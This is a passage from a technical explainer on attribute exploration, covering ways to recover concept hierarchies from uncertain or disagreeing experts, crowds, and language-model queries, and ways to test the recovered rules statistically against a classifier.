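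Stumme's result also contains an error that exploration is supposed to prevent. In a complete graph, every point has a line to every other point. A graph is Eulerian if a closed route can use each line exactly once, and Hamiltonian if a closed route can visit each point exactly once. During the dialogue, the expert rejects the rule that complete graphs are connected, Eulerian and Hamiltonian, and accepts a weaker one without "Eulerian". The printed list nevertheless contains the rejected rule, with the complete graphs on two and four points as its only exceptions. The rule is also false for complete graphs with every larger even number of points, because an odd number of lines meets at each point.

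The error also affects another rule, from which Stumme concludes that only two graphs are complete, planar (can be drawn without crossing lines) and Hamiltonian. The complete graph on four points is a third, and it appears in his table. The paper also includes the counterexample that led the expert to reject the false rule, so a program could have found the error by checking every rule in the final list against every recorded counterexample. An analyst can do this at the end of any exploration without asking the expert more questions.

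## Experts who are unsure or disagree

So far, the expert has answered every question with "yes" or with a complete counterexample. In practice, experts often know that a rule is false without remembering every label of the picture that breaks it, and sometimes they don't know whether the rule is false. Some versions of exploration accept incomplete counterexamples and "I don't know" as answers, and others accept answers from several people, even if they contradict each other.

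### Tables with question marks

Each entry in an unsure expert's table is a cross, a definite "no", or a question mark. In *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, Felde and Stumme (2022) define how to judge implications in such a table. A row refutes an implication only if it certainly has every label on the left and certainly lacks at least one on the right. An implication is possible if it holds for at least one way of filling in the question marks, and certain if it holds for every way.

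Suppose the expert knows every cell of the classifier table except one, and can't say whether flying fish get the label "winged".

| Rule | If the cell is "no" | If the cell is a cross | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → w | holds | holds | certain |
| ws → b | holds | fails | possible |
| f → w | fails | holds | possible |
| w → b | fails | fails | false (bat) |

The hierarchy has ten categories either way, and eight of them are the same, as with the cuts at 0.5 and 0.3. Of the 256 implications over the four labels, 99 are certainly true, 139 are certainly false and 18 depend on the cell. The 99 that are certainly true all follow from b → w, which by itself allows twelve categories.

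If some questions go unanswered, the exploration gives a range of possible hierarchies, which *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* describes as an interval. The smallest hierarchy contains only the categories that the recorded rows already prove (eight in this example), and the largest contains all those that the accepted rules still allow (twelve). If the definite answers are correct, the true hierarchy lies between these two.

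One gap in the expert's knowledge can cause several "unknown" answers. If the program starts with all six rows and moves on whenever the expert is unsure, it asks about f → w, fs → w, ws → b, wfs → b and b → w. The expert can answer only the last question, because the other four depend on the flying fish. Running the classifier on a few pictures of flying fish would answer those four, so an analyst who gets several "unknown" answers should look for the cell that causes them before looking for a better expert.

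The analyst can also use question marks for scores close to the threshold. If they enter one for any "winged" score between 0.3 and 0.5, every rule that is certain holds whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5.

### Counterexamples with gaps

An expert can refute a rule without knowing every label that applies to the counterexample. Borchmann and Ganter describe a partial counterexample with two sets of labels, U for those the object certainly has and V for those it has or may have. It refutes the rule A → B if U contains every label in A and V lacks at least one label in B.

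In the seven-question run, the program asked whether all birds are winged and swim (b → ws). Suppose the expert remembers only that some picture labelled "bird" was not labelled "swims". Then U is b and V is bwf, which is enough to refute the rule. The program next asks about b → w, and when the expert accepts it, the program can add a cross for "winged" to the incomplete row. Whether the bird flies is still unknown, so no row in the table certainly has the labels b, w and f, and the program has to ask about bwf → s. The expert then has to name a flying bird that doesn't swim. The run takes eight questions instead of seven, but the result is just as complete.

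Filling in cells from accepted rules also guards against hidden contradictions. Borchmann and Ganter warn that the answers can be inconsistent even if no counterexample refutes any accepted rule. For example, the flying fish with its question mark refutes neither f → w nor ws → b, so an expert could accept both. But if f → w is true, flying fish are winged, and since they also swim, ws → b would make them birds, which they are not. A program that checks only for refuted rules would miss this and return the same eight categories as when the expert forgot the flying fish. If the program instead fills in the cross after the expert accepts f → w, the completed row refutes ws → b.

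When the answers describe a model, this inferred cross also predicts how the classifier will label flying fish, and the analyst can test the prediction on actual pictures. If the classifier doesn't label them "winged", the expert was wrong to accept f → w.

Borchmann and Ganter's guarantees hold only if the expert is consistent, meaning that every counterexample can be completed without breaking a rule the expert has accepted. They say this assumption is probably unrealistic. Checking for consistency can be very slow if the background knowledge consists of arbitrary logical formulas, but they expect the formulas to be simple in practice, since most describe only how the columns relate to each other.

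### Experts who each know a part

A group of experts may know enough together even if none of them knows every attribute. In *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration*, Hanika and Zumbrägel give each expert a subset of the attributes. An expert can judge a rule only if all its attributes are in that subset. Suppose Anna knows when the classifier gives the labels b, w and f, and Ben knows when it gives w, f and s. Anna can confirm b → w, but neither of them can judge ws → b, so they end up with twelve categories instead of the correct ten. If Ben knew about b, w and s instead, they would recover the exact hierarchy.

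Hanika and Zumbrägel prove which divisions of the attributes among experts are sufficient when the hierarchy follows from rules with at most k attributes on the left and one on the right. The group can recover every such hierarchy if and only if each set of k + 1 attributes lies within some expert's subset. The number of experts needed grows quickly. With eight attributes, four per expert and rules with up to two attributes on the left, the group needs at least 14 experts.

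Experts can refute more rules by combining their counterexamples. Anna knows that the classifier labels the sparrow "bird", and Ben knows that it doesn't label the sparrow "swims". Neither can refute b → s alone, but together they can, provided they mean the same sparrow. The program therefore needs a name for each counterexample. For a classifier, this should be the image's file name, because two people who both say "sparrow" may remember different pictures with different labels. Combining counterexamples can only refute rules, so to establish ws → b, someone still has to judge all three labels together.

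Hanika and Zumbrägel also allow for experts who may accept a false rule because they don't know all the counterexamples. If one expert accepts a rule and another gives a counterexample, the method rejects the rule. It can save time by asking only some of the qualified experts, but then it may miss the one who knows a counterexample. Every counterexample has to be correct, because the method has no way to reject a false one. Hanika and Zumbrägel mention majority voting and measures of trust as possible remedies but don't work them out.

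The gaps in people's knowledge rarely follow the columns. In 2019, Felde and Stumme adapted exploration to experts who each know some of the cells and some of the rules. (A journal version, *Interactive collaborative exploration using incomplete contexts*, appeared in 2023, according to the University of Kassel.) Their approach assumes that everyone's knowledge is part of the same truth. The program can then merge two tables cell by cell, replacing a question mark in one with a cross or a "no" from the other, as long as no cell has a cross in one table and a "no" in the other.

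### Experts who contradict each other

Majority voting seems an obvious way to settle contradictions, but it works badly for implications. Suppose three experts have these views of a classifier:

| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b → w | yes | yes | no | yes |
| w → f | yes | no | yes | yes |
| b → f | yes | no | no | no |

Each expert's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts two rules and rejects b → f, which follows from them. If the exploration settled each question by vote, the experts would never vote on b → f after accepting the first two rules, so the result would include a rule that two of the three experts reject.

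Voting on each cell of the table doesn't help, because the majority row can violate a rule that every expert's row satisfies. If three experts record the same picture as bws, w and s, all three rows satisfy ws → b, but the majority row is ws, which violates it.

Felde and Stumme (2021), in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts*, also advise against merging opposed views, because a vote can be wrong and a small change in the data can produce very different rules. Instead, they look for what the experts agree on. The program keeps a separate table of counterexamples for each expert and treats the tables as if they were stacked. A group shares a rule only if everyone in it accepts the rule, so a single counterexample in one member's table excludes it.

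The program first explores the rules that all the experts share. It then explores the rules shared by smaller and smaller groups, down to individuals, using the rules already found as background knowledge. These later explorations are needed because once one expert refutes a rule in the first, the program doesn't ask the others about it, even though they might all accept it. Five experts form 31 groups, but an analyst can limit the exploration to the groups that matter.

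Felde and Stumme illustrate the method with the timetable of ten bus and tram lines in Kassel, where weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays take the place of three experts. On all three kinds of day, every line that runs in the early evening also runs during working hours. The reverse is true only on Sundays. The exploration takes twelve questions if the program records which days each rule holds on, and fifteen if it keeps only the rules that hold for the whole group. A timetable is always consistent, so the example doesn't show how well the method works with people.

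The 2022 paper extends the approach to experts who contradict each other and have gaps in their knowledge. It doesn't assume a true table behind their answers, so it suits matters of opinion as well as factual questions that some experts get wrong. Felde and Stumme argue that without access to the truth, any attempt to merge incompatible answers discards information and introduces errors. Their method therefore identifies the conflicts and leaves others to resolve them.

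### Many people and a tree of categories

If hundreds of people answer simple questions, it may be more useful to estimate how likely each hierarchy is. Sun, Fox and colleagues (2015) do this in *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing*, using workers recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They assume that the categories form a tree, so each category has exactly one category directly above it. Even with this restriction, five categories can form 1,296 different trees, and ten can form more than two billion.

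At first, every tree is equally likely. The program then asks questions such as "Is orange a type of fruit?" It avoids asking whether "fruit" is directly above "orange", because the answer changes if the list also includes "citrus fruit". The model of errors has a single parameter γ, the chance that an answer is wrong. After each answer, the probability of a tree T changes as follows:

new P(T) ∝ old P(T) × (1 − γ) if T agrees with the answer,

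new P(T) ∝ old P(T) × γ if it doesn't.

With γ = 0.1, one "yes" makes each tree that has orange somewhere below fruit nine times as likely, relative to the other trees, as it was before. Later answers can outweigh a wrong one, so a wrong answer doesn't permanently exclude the right tree as it could in an exploration.

There are too many trees to store a probability for each, so the program keeps one weight for every possible link between a category and the one directly above it. The probability of a tree is proportional to the product of its link weights. After each answer, the program draws a sample of trees (10,000 in the simulations), adjusts their importance with the rule above, and calculates new link weights that fit the sample.

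The method rates each possible question by how informative the less informative of its two answers would be, then asks the question with the highest rating. (The printed formula would pick the least informative question, which is presumably a misprint.) In simulations with up to 15 categories and error rates of 0, 5 and 10 percent, this method always recovered the right tree. Random questions did not for 15 categories when the answers contained errors. Most questions about randomly chosen pairs get a "no", which reveals little. Without errors, 141 of the first 200 questions chosen by the method got a "yes", compared with 54 of 200 random ones.

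Sun and colleagues also compared their method with DELUGE, an earlier program that asks workers to label individual items and builds a hierarchy from labels that occur together. They used 33 categories and treated the lexical database WordNet as the correct answer. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a true link a higher probability than a false one.

| Method | Answers used | Score |
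|---|---|---|
| DELUGE | 1,600 | 0.79 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.82 |
| DELUGE | 49,500 | 0.82 |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,000 | 0.97 |

Sun and colleagues describe 0.97 as very close to what experts achieve, but the score makes the result look better than it is. A tree of 33 categories has 33 true links and more than a thousand false ones. If the score covers all of them, about 32 false links rank above each true one on average.

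In a test on parts of the body, the resulting tree put "thumb" and "ring finger" directly under "upper body" instead of under "hand". Only one worker in eight had agreed that a ring finger is part of an arm, and since the tree had "hand" under "arm", it couldn't put the finger under "hand". The program estimates the error rate from how often workers disagree, so it treats a mistake that nearly everyone makes as reliable information, and adding more workers would not have helped. The workers spent an average of only about four seconds on each set of five questions.

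The most likely tree classified tomatoes as fruit, but with a substantial probability that they were vegetables instead. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of uncertainty or disagreement, but some workers may have thought that tomatoes are both, which a tree cannot represent. Applied to the classifier's lattice, this method would therefore show uncertainty even if everyone knew the exact hierarchy.

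### One disputed rule

Suppose Anna and Ben now know all four labels and agree on everything except ws → b. Anna accepts the rule, but Ben rejects it because he remembers a photograph of a diving beetle that the classifier labelled w, f and s but not b.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the attributes | every counterexample is correct | Ben's row refutes the rule, which leaves 12 categories |
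| Pooling knowledge | people have gaps but never contradict each other | 12 categories if Anna changes her answer to "unknown", otherwise no consistent result |
| Shared views | nothing about who is right | b → w as the shared view (12 categories), with ws → b as Anna's own (10 categories) |
| Bayesian trees | errors are random and the categories form a tree | the same probabilities as before the two answers |

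The first approach gives ten categories if the program asks only Anna. The last approach requires the analyst to treat "winged swimmer" as a category and ask whether it lies inside "bird". Every tree agrees with one of the two answers and disagrees with the other, so every tree's probability is multiplied by γ(1 − γ) and their relative probabilities stay the same. A third person's answer would break the tie, even if that person had never used the classifier.

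The analyst should run the classifier on Ben's photograph before combining any opinions. If Ben is right, the rule is false no matter how many people agree with Anna.

Dividing the attributes makes sense when different people have worked on different parts of a model, for example if one has tested its labels and another has built detectors for its inner layers. The analyst should make sure that somebody can judge each combination of attributes likely to matter. Pooling is better if everyone understands the attributes in the same way but has seen different pictures. If people hold firm and incompatible views, exploring their shared views gives the analyst a list of disputed rules to test on the model. The Bayesian method suits large numbers of people who can compare categories in pairs, and subjects that a tree describes reasonably well. Its published tests all measured what people think about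 things like body parts, kitchenware and food, so they don't show how well a crowd can judge a model.

### What a disagreement about a model can mean

If the classifier doesn't label Ben's beetle "bird", Anna was wrong and the rule is false. If it does, Ben misremembered the labels or answered from his knowledge of insects. His other answers are worth checking for reliance on outside knowledge too, because it is likely to affect every rule on which the classifier and zoology differ.

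Sometimes both experts accept what the classifier did and still disagree about the rule. Anna may have been thinking only of photographs, while Ben's picture is a drawing. The question was then poorly worded, and the analyst has to decide which pictures the hierarchy should cover and ask again. Columns filled in by people rather than by the classifier cause similar disagreements. If "swims" is such a column, one annotator may give a cross to a duck sitting on a lake and another may not.

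The classifier may also be inconsistent. Suppose it labels the beetle "bird" in 60 of 100 slightly different crops of the same photograph. Anna and Ben may then both be accurately reporting what they saw. A question mark would be misleading because it stands for a definite value that someone could look up, and this cell has no such value. The analyst can give each crop its own row, which makes ws → b false, or record how often the rule holds.

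Agreement between experts is weaker evidence about a model than about the world. Two zoologists could easily both assume that a classifier groups whales with other mammals when it actually goes by body shape and groups them with fish. Some undisputed rules are therefore worth testing, especially those that are also true of the real animals.

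## Letting the model answer the questions

Anna and Ben needed the classifier to settle their dispute about the diving beetle. The analyst can also have the model answer the questions from the start. The expert then chooses the attributes, reads the resulting rules and judges the doubtful ones, but doesn't have to remember how the classifier labels cases such as flying fish. However, a model can answer only some kinds of question directly, and a language model may answer about the world when the analyst is asking about the model.

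### Membership and equivalence queries

Dana Angluin's theory of exact learning, from the late 1980s, describes a learner that asks an oracle two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a single example belongs to the target. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a whole hypothesis is correct, and if the hypothesis is wrong, the oracle returns a counterexample.

In the classifier example, one possible membership query is whether any kind of picture gets exactly the labels f and s. The answer is yes, because the flying fish does. For w and s the answer is no. One possible equivalence query is whether the rules b → w and f → w describe the classifier completely. They don't, and the flying fish is a counterexample because it breaks f → w. The set ws is another counterexample, because it satisfies both rules but no picture gets exactly those labels.

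The questions in attribute exploration lie between membership and equivalence queries. The rule ws → b holds if the answer to the membership query is no for both ws and wfs, the only label sets with w and s but without b. With thirty labels, the same rule would exclude 2²⁷ label sets, more than 134 million. Exploration needs no equivalence queries, because the list of rules is complete once no questions remain. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (2021) describes a variant called learning from entailments, in which the examples are rules. A membership query is then a question about whether one rule holds, like an implication question, except that a "no" never comes with a counterexample.

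A network can't compare a list of rules with its own behaviour, so it can't answer equivalence queries. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls such queries almost always infeasible for practical systems, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) expresses doubt that people could answer them either. A finite number of membership queries is generally not enough to identify the target, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes. The usual solution is to test the rules on random examples and use any example where the rules and the network disagree as the counterexample. This gives the same kind of approximate guarantee as the random label sets in approximate exploration.

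Even membership queries can be difficult. An analyst can run the classifier on a picture to get its labels, but can't use the classifier to produce a picture with the labels w and s. The queries are much easier if the attributes describe the input, because the analyst can then build an input with any combination of them.

### What if-then rules leave out

*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapts an algorithm by Angluin and others that learns if-then rules from both kinds of query. Networks can't answer equivalence queries, so the researchers used batches of random examples instead. Networks also don't take rows of crosses as input, so the researchers used a template to turn each row into a sentence. They needed a new algorithm because networks' behaviour rarely fits if-then rules exactly.

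Suppose a model labels everything "land", "water" or both, so the possible label sets are {land}, {water} and {land, water}. Neither label implies the other, and without any implications, the rules also allow the empty set, meaning a thing that is neither on land nor in water. The true rule is "land or water", which no implication can express, because any implication that excluded the empty set would also exclude {land} or {water}.

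A system's Horn envelope is the strongest set of implications that holds of it, named after the logicians' term for if-then rules of this kind, Horn rules. The envelope allows every label set that occurs and every intersection of such sets. For the picture classifier, it consists of b → w and ws → b, which also allow four label sets that no kind of picture has: bw, w, f and the empty set. Two "or" rules would exclude them: every picture gets "flies" or "swims", and whatever flies is winged or swims. Both rules are true of the classifier, but neither can be derived from its hierarchy.

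Angluin's original algorithm can run forever on such a model. In the land and water example, it starts with no rules and may get the empty set as a counterexample, because every picture has at least one label. It then adds every rule that would exclude the empty set, including "everything is on land" and "everything is in water". A whale refutes the first rule and a camel refutes the second. This leaves the algorithm with no rules again, and the same three counterexamples can repeat forever. Blum and colleagues give a slightly larger example of this loop.

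Blum and colleagues' algorithm keeps the camel and the whale on record. Their label sets, {land} and {water}, intersect in the empty set, so no implication true of both can exclude it. The algorithm therefore adds the rule "land or water", which stops the empty set from coming back as a counterexample. At the end it discards the "or" rules and returns only the implications, which Blum and colleagues prove are the canonical basis of the envelope. An analyst should keep the discarded rules too, because they show which label sets the hierarchy wrongly allows.

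The number of equivalence queries depends on how many sets are wrongly allowed. With n labels, m rules in the basis and k wrongly allowed sets, the algorithm asks at most (2n + 1)(m + k) of them. In the classifier example, k is 4. But if a classifier gave every picture at least 15 of 30 labels, and every such combination occurred, k would exceed 459 million. Finding Horn envelopes quickly in every case is provably as hard as quickly learning arbitrary logical formulas, a problem known to be hard.

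Their proof gives each label a second column for its absence, like the n̄ columns for inactive neurons. With a "not land" column, the lost rule becomes the implication "not land → water". An analyst can add such columns to keep "or" rules in the hierarchy, but this makes the hierarchy larger. Adding four columns increases the classifier's categories from ten to 21, one of which is empty.

### Occupations and pronouns

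Blum and colleagues tested their approach on four language models of the BERT family, which predict missing words. The template produced sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." Each row had 26 columns, with five for time periods, nine for parts of the world, ten for occupations and two for genders. For a membership query, the program turned the row into a sentence, let the model fill the blank with "He" or "She", and checked whether the pronoun matched the gender in the row. For each simulated equivalence query, it generated a batch of random rows. They limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries and did ten runs per model at each limit.

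With 200 queries, all ten runs on all four models produced these five rules:

- nurse, male → ⊥
- priest, female → ⊥
- mathematician, female → ⊥
- footballer, female → ⊥
- banker, female → ⊥

The symbol ⊥ means that the combination never occurs. Since the experiment assumed that every blank gets one of two pronouns, the first rule places "nurse" inside the category of things that get "She". For a male German nurse born in 1905, for instance, a RoBERTa model gave "She" a probability of 0.79 and "He" 0.07. These answers describe the model, whereas an expert on the world would reject all five rules because there are male nurses and female bankers.

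Some rules are stranger. In all ten runs with BERT-large, the learner concluded that every lawyer who got "She" was from Australia. In eight of the ten, it concluded that male fashion designers were all from the Americas, and in eight that they were all born before 1875. If both rules are right, only one of the 60 sentences about fashion designers got "He". But the learner starts with rules that are too strong, so these may also be rules it had not yet corrected. With 100 queries, it concluded in seven of ten runs on RoBERTa-large that all male singers were born before 1875. With 200 queries, it did so in fewer than seven.

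Testing every sentence the template allows would give the exact rules. The template has six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value, so there are only 660 sentences. By comparison, one run of the method with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours. The method becomes worthwhile with many more attributes, so this experiment is mainly a demonstration. The agreement with a simpler probing experiment is also weaker support than it seems, because Blum and colleagues had used that experiment to pick ten occupations with a clear bias.

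### Asking for the hierarchy outright

A language model that follows instructions can answer questions about categories and also suggest the categories. Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, built hierarchies this way with GPT-3.5. They started with a broad category, such as "Animals", and asked for its most important subcategories, then for the subcategories of those, and so on. They asked for a short description of each new category and included it in later questions as context. They also checked that the category was neither an individual thing nor a part of something, and that it belonged under the category that had produced it. Finally, they asked how the new category related to those already in the hierarchy, skipping questions whose answers followed from earlier answers.

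The nine hierarchies ranged from 24 categories for goats ($0.11) to 1,385 for plants ($12.45). Each category took between 21 and 50 questions on average. For buildings, the checks removed 624 candidates and left 402. Early versions without enough context had drifted from "tree" to "apple" to "iPad". Funk and colleagues had no reference to score the results against, but judged them quite reasonable on inspection.

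GPT-3.5's answers were sometimes inconsistent. It placed hospitals under healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities under commercial buildings, but denied that hospitals are commercial buildings. It also placed iced coffee under coffee and coffee under hot beverages, which would make iced coffee a hot beverage. Funk and colleagues suggest that language itself may be vague in this way. A hierarchy can't contain such inconsistencies, so their program assumed that anything in a category also belongs to every broader category, without asking the model again.

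This conflict can't arise in a formal context. If every object with a cross under "hospital" has one under "healthcare facility", and every object with a cross under "healthcare facility" has one under "commercial building", then every hospital has a cross under "commercial building" too. An analyst who wants to know how a model sorts hospitals should therefore show it descriptions or pictures of individual buildings and compute the implications from its answers. If the model calls a clinic a healthcare facility but not a commercial building, the clinic is a counterexample to the doubtful link. That counterexample would be lost if the program imposed consistency instead.

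The result also depends on how the program collects suggestions. The program sent GPT-3.5 each request for subcategories 100 times and followed up only the beginnings of answers that appeared often enough. With a threshold of 20 out of 100, "show goats" had no subcategories. At 10 it gained "Nigerian Dwarf Show Goats", and at 5 the next level included "Coat color/pattern", which isn't a kind of goat. Any report of the hierarchy should include this threshold, just as it should include any cutoff on a neuron's activation.

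### How much the wording matters

*Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wording in a more controlled way. EL is a description logic whose rules can combine categories with "and" and mention relations, as in "a carnivore is an animal that eats some meat". The program receives a list of category and relation names and tries to reconstruct an existing ontology. In a membership query, the program asks the model whether one category is a subcategory of another. The program replaces equivalence queries with random rules that the model judges true or false. *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi, 2024) had tested GPT and other models on rules written by an ontology engineer.

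The 2025 experiments used four open models on five small ontologies, about animals, cells, football, family generations and a university. The questions used either a formal syntax ("Person SubClassOf Human") or ordinary English ("Can Person be considered a subcategory of Human?"). The short instructions asked only for "True" or "False". The detailed ones added, among other things, that statements with many terms are probably false and that the model should answer "False" if unsure. In the table, precision is the share of learned rules that hold in the original ontology, recall is the share of the original's rules that the program recovered, and F1 combines the two.

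| Questions | Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal | short | 0.165 | 0.930 | 0.262 |
| English | short | 0.414 | 0.811 | 0.511 |
| formal | detailed | 0.326 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| English | detailed | 0.603 | 0.506 | 0.454 |

When a program with full access to the ontology answered the questions instead, precision was 1 and F1 was between 0.885 and 1. The low scores therefore come mainly from the models' answers, not the learning method.

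The effect can be more extreme than the averages suggest. On the cell ontology, with formal questions and short instructions, the model Mixtral accepted so much that every possible rule followed. In a hierarchy, this would merge all the categories into one. With English questions and detailed instructions, the program learned no rules from the same model and the same names, and neither result shows how Mixtral sorts cells.

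Some models tended to answer "True" to long questions regardless of content. Magnini and colleagues shortened the questions by dropping categories that already followed from others and by splitting questions with several conclusions. This raised the F1 score of Mistral, a smaller model, from about 0.5 to about 0.7 on English questions. Attribute exploration can also split conclusions, since b → ws is equivalent to b → w and b → s together. Splitting conclusions doesn't shorten long premises, so the shorter versions mentioned earlier are more useful for those.

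Larger models did not always give better answers. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.49, while Mixtral, with 47 billion, averaged 0.436. Both models are old, as are GPT-3.5 and the BERT family, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of 2026. Current models would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but someone would have to measure whether their answers depend less on the wording.

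The wording of fill-in-the-blank sentences also affects the answers. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a template's grammatical tense changed the links between gender and occupation. An analyst can test for this by giving each wording its own column and counting the rows where the columns differ. Averaging the answers would hide these differences. If "Is this animal winged?" and "Does this animal have wings?" produce different crosses for many pictures, the attribute isn't stable enough to support rules.

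### Probing a model or replacing an expert

Mistral's version of the animal ontology contained the rule that carnivores are mammals. This is an error in an ontology of animals, because many carnivores are not mammals, but it is one of the more interesting results for someone who wants to know what Mistral's answers imply about carnivores. Magnini and colleagues score their program against existing ontologies, so their figures measure how well a model replaces an expert on the subject. A model could get a low score even if the program recovered the model's own categories perfectly.

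The two aims call for different decisions throughout the procedure:

| Decision | Replacing an expert on the subject | Probing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | use what gives the most correct answers | fix several wordings in advance and report all results |
| Instructions | tell the model how to handle doubtful cases | keep them to the format of the answer |
| Contradictions | repair them | record them as results |
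| Retrieved documents | include them | leave them out |
| Standard of comparison | what is true of the subject | what the model does |

Existing studies mostly follow the middle column. Funk and colleagues chose the word "subcategory" over "type" or "subclass" because it gave the most convincing results, a criterion that favours answers people already find plausible. Magnini and colleagues stored only the first answer to each question and counted a rule as true if it followed from accepted rules, even when the model had rejected it. These are sensible ways to build an ontology, but they remove evidence of the model's inconsistency.

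The conflict is clearest when the prompt includes retrieved documents. In Yang and Lee's study of rare diseases, a program searched disease descriptions for passages relevant to each question and added them to the prompt. The model then looked for a counterexample among up to ten candidate diseases and accepted the rule if it found none. The reference data covered 122 diseases with ataxia, a disorder of coordination, and 160 symptoms and other findings.

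Each main run began with ten attributes. Yang and Lee also ran the exploration without retrieval, but used different and larger models for this:

| Model | Retrieval | Diseases found | Attributes | Rules accepted | F1, crosses | F1, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | yes | 18 | 46 | 99 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Llama3.2 3B | yes | 44 | 68 | 298 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | yes | 36 | 36 | 263 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
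| GPT-4o-mini | no | 15 | 30 | 62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | no | 27 | 69 | 378 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The runs without retrieval scored higher, but retrieval may not be the reason. These runs also used different models and ended after 10 and 12 rounds instead of 20, so they covered fewer diseases than the larger runs with retrieval. Yang and Lee warn against comparing the runs directly. They conclude that documents help the exploration continue by supplying new diseases and attributes. Testing how documents affect accuracy would require running the same model on the same table with and without them.

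In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged all 19,520 combinations of disease and symptom, at a cost of $0.38. Only 22 percent of its crosses were correct, yet 91 percent of the resulting rules counted as correct. This may be partly because a rule counts as correct whenever no disease in the reference table meets its premise. A high score for rules therefore doesn't make up for unreliable crosses.

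The answers also conflicted with each other. In a run that started with 20 attributes, Llama3.2 accepted 404 rules, and the program logged 132 contradictions between accepted rules and the model's own table. None of them led to a correction. A human expert reviewing the result could start with this log, since each entry lists a disease and the symptoms involved.

Retrieval is a reasonable choice when the model is replacing an expert, even without a clean measurement, because a small model is unlikely to know the symptoms of rare diseases on its own. When the goal is to probe the model, retrieval contaminates the answers. If the retrieved text describes whales as mammals, a model can answer correctly by repeating it, and replacing the text could change the hierarchy while the model stays the same. The hierarchy would then describe the model and documents together. That is useful if people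 will use the two together, but the analyst has to state whether the hierarchy describes the model alone or the combination.

### Whether the answers match the sorting

Even without documents, a model may answer that all whales are mammals and still sort photographs of whales with the fish. The rule whale → mammal then holds for its answers but not for its sorting. Answering and sorting produce two different tables, so neither result is a mistake in the exploration.

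The pronoun experiment comes closer to sorting than the others. The program gave BERT sentences about nurses and recorded the pronouns, rather than asking whether nurses are women, so the rules summarise what the model did with individual cases. GPT-3.5 and the models that Magnini and colleagues tested received questions about whole categories, which invite textbook answers. Funk and colleagues found that their animal and plant hierarchies resembled everyday ideas more than scientific taxonomy, and that some categories reflected an American point of view. They leave open the question of what such hierarchies represent.

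None of these studies compared what a model says about categories with how it treats their members in a separate task. Asking about individual objects reduces the risk that the model's answers differ from the groupings it uses, but doesn't remove it. A model that recognises a whale in a photograph may answer "mammal" because its training text contained that fact, even if it groups the same photograph with sharks when nobody mentions mammals. Sorting tasks that avoid the category names, such as asking which two of three photographs belong together, are therefore more informative.

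The expert's role is to notice where the tables are likely to differ. Someone who knows that whales resemble fish, or that iced coffee isn't hot, can pick objects for which a memorised fact and a visible similarity suggest opposite answers. A random batch may contain few such objects. The expert should also check the accepted rules for any that are suspiciously correct, because a hierarchy that matches the textbook in every detail may simply repeat it.

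## Checking the recovered hierarchy against the model

Whether a rule seems too textbook-perfect or absurd, the analyst can test it by checking what the model does with inputs not used in the questioning. Stronger tests change the model's internal state or use a model with a deliberately built-in hierarchy.

### Counting violations on new pictures

If the rule b → w holds, every picture the classifier labels "bird" will also get the label "winged". To test this, the analyst runs the classifier on a new collection of pictures and computes the violation rate, which is the share of pictures labelled "bird" that are not also labelled "winged". Nobody has to look at the pictures, because both labels come from the classifier.

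The collection must exclude pictures the analyst used to set thresholds, train detectors or fill the starting table. During exploration, the expert answers questions only about rules with no exception in the table, so every accepted rule has a violation rate of zero on those pictures, whether or not it holds elsewhere.

Suppose the expert has forgotten flying fish again and accepted f → w, and the classifier breaks this rule on 2 percent of the pictures it labels "flies". If the analyst checks 60 of those pictures at random, the chance of finding no violation is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30. The analyst needs 149 pictures for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

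In practice nobody knows the rate beforehand. If n random pictures contain no violation, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. If no pictures break the rule, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 5 percent for 60 pictures, 1 percent for 300 and 0.1 percent for 3,000. If three of 300 pictures break the rule, the estimated rate is 1 percent and the upper bound is about 2.6 percent.

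These bounds apply to one rule at a time. With 50 rules, two or three of the bounds could be too low by chance. An analyst who wants 95 percent confidence in all 50 together can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/50, which gives a bound of about 6.9/n.

Only pictures that meet the premise count towards n. If the classifier labels one picture in 500 both "winged" and "swims", testing ws → b on 300 pictures requires a collection of about 150,000. The violation rate also needs to be compared with the share of all pictures that lack the conclusion's label. In a collection from an aviary, 98 percent of all pictures might be labelled "winged". A violation rate of 2 percent for f → w would then show only that pictures labelled "flies" are no more likely than others to be labelled "winged".

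Even when an accepted rule has a low failure rate, rules derived from it may fail often. Suppose 1,000 pictures get the label "flies", and the 20 without "winged" are all flying fish. The flying fish and 20 ducks also get "swims". The rule f → w fails on 2 percent of the pictures that meet its premise. Together with ws → b, it implies fs → b, which fails on 20 of the 40 pictures that meet its premise. The analyst should therefore also test some derived rules with narrow premises, especially those that place a small category somewhere surprising.

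Rejected rules are also worth checking, since each rejection may depend on a single picture. If the classifier assigns "winged" to 19 pictures of flying fish but not to a twentieth, the separate category f exists only because of that one picture.

### Looking for violations on purpose

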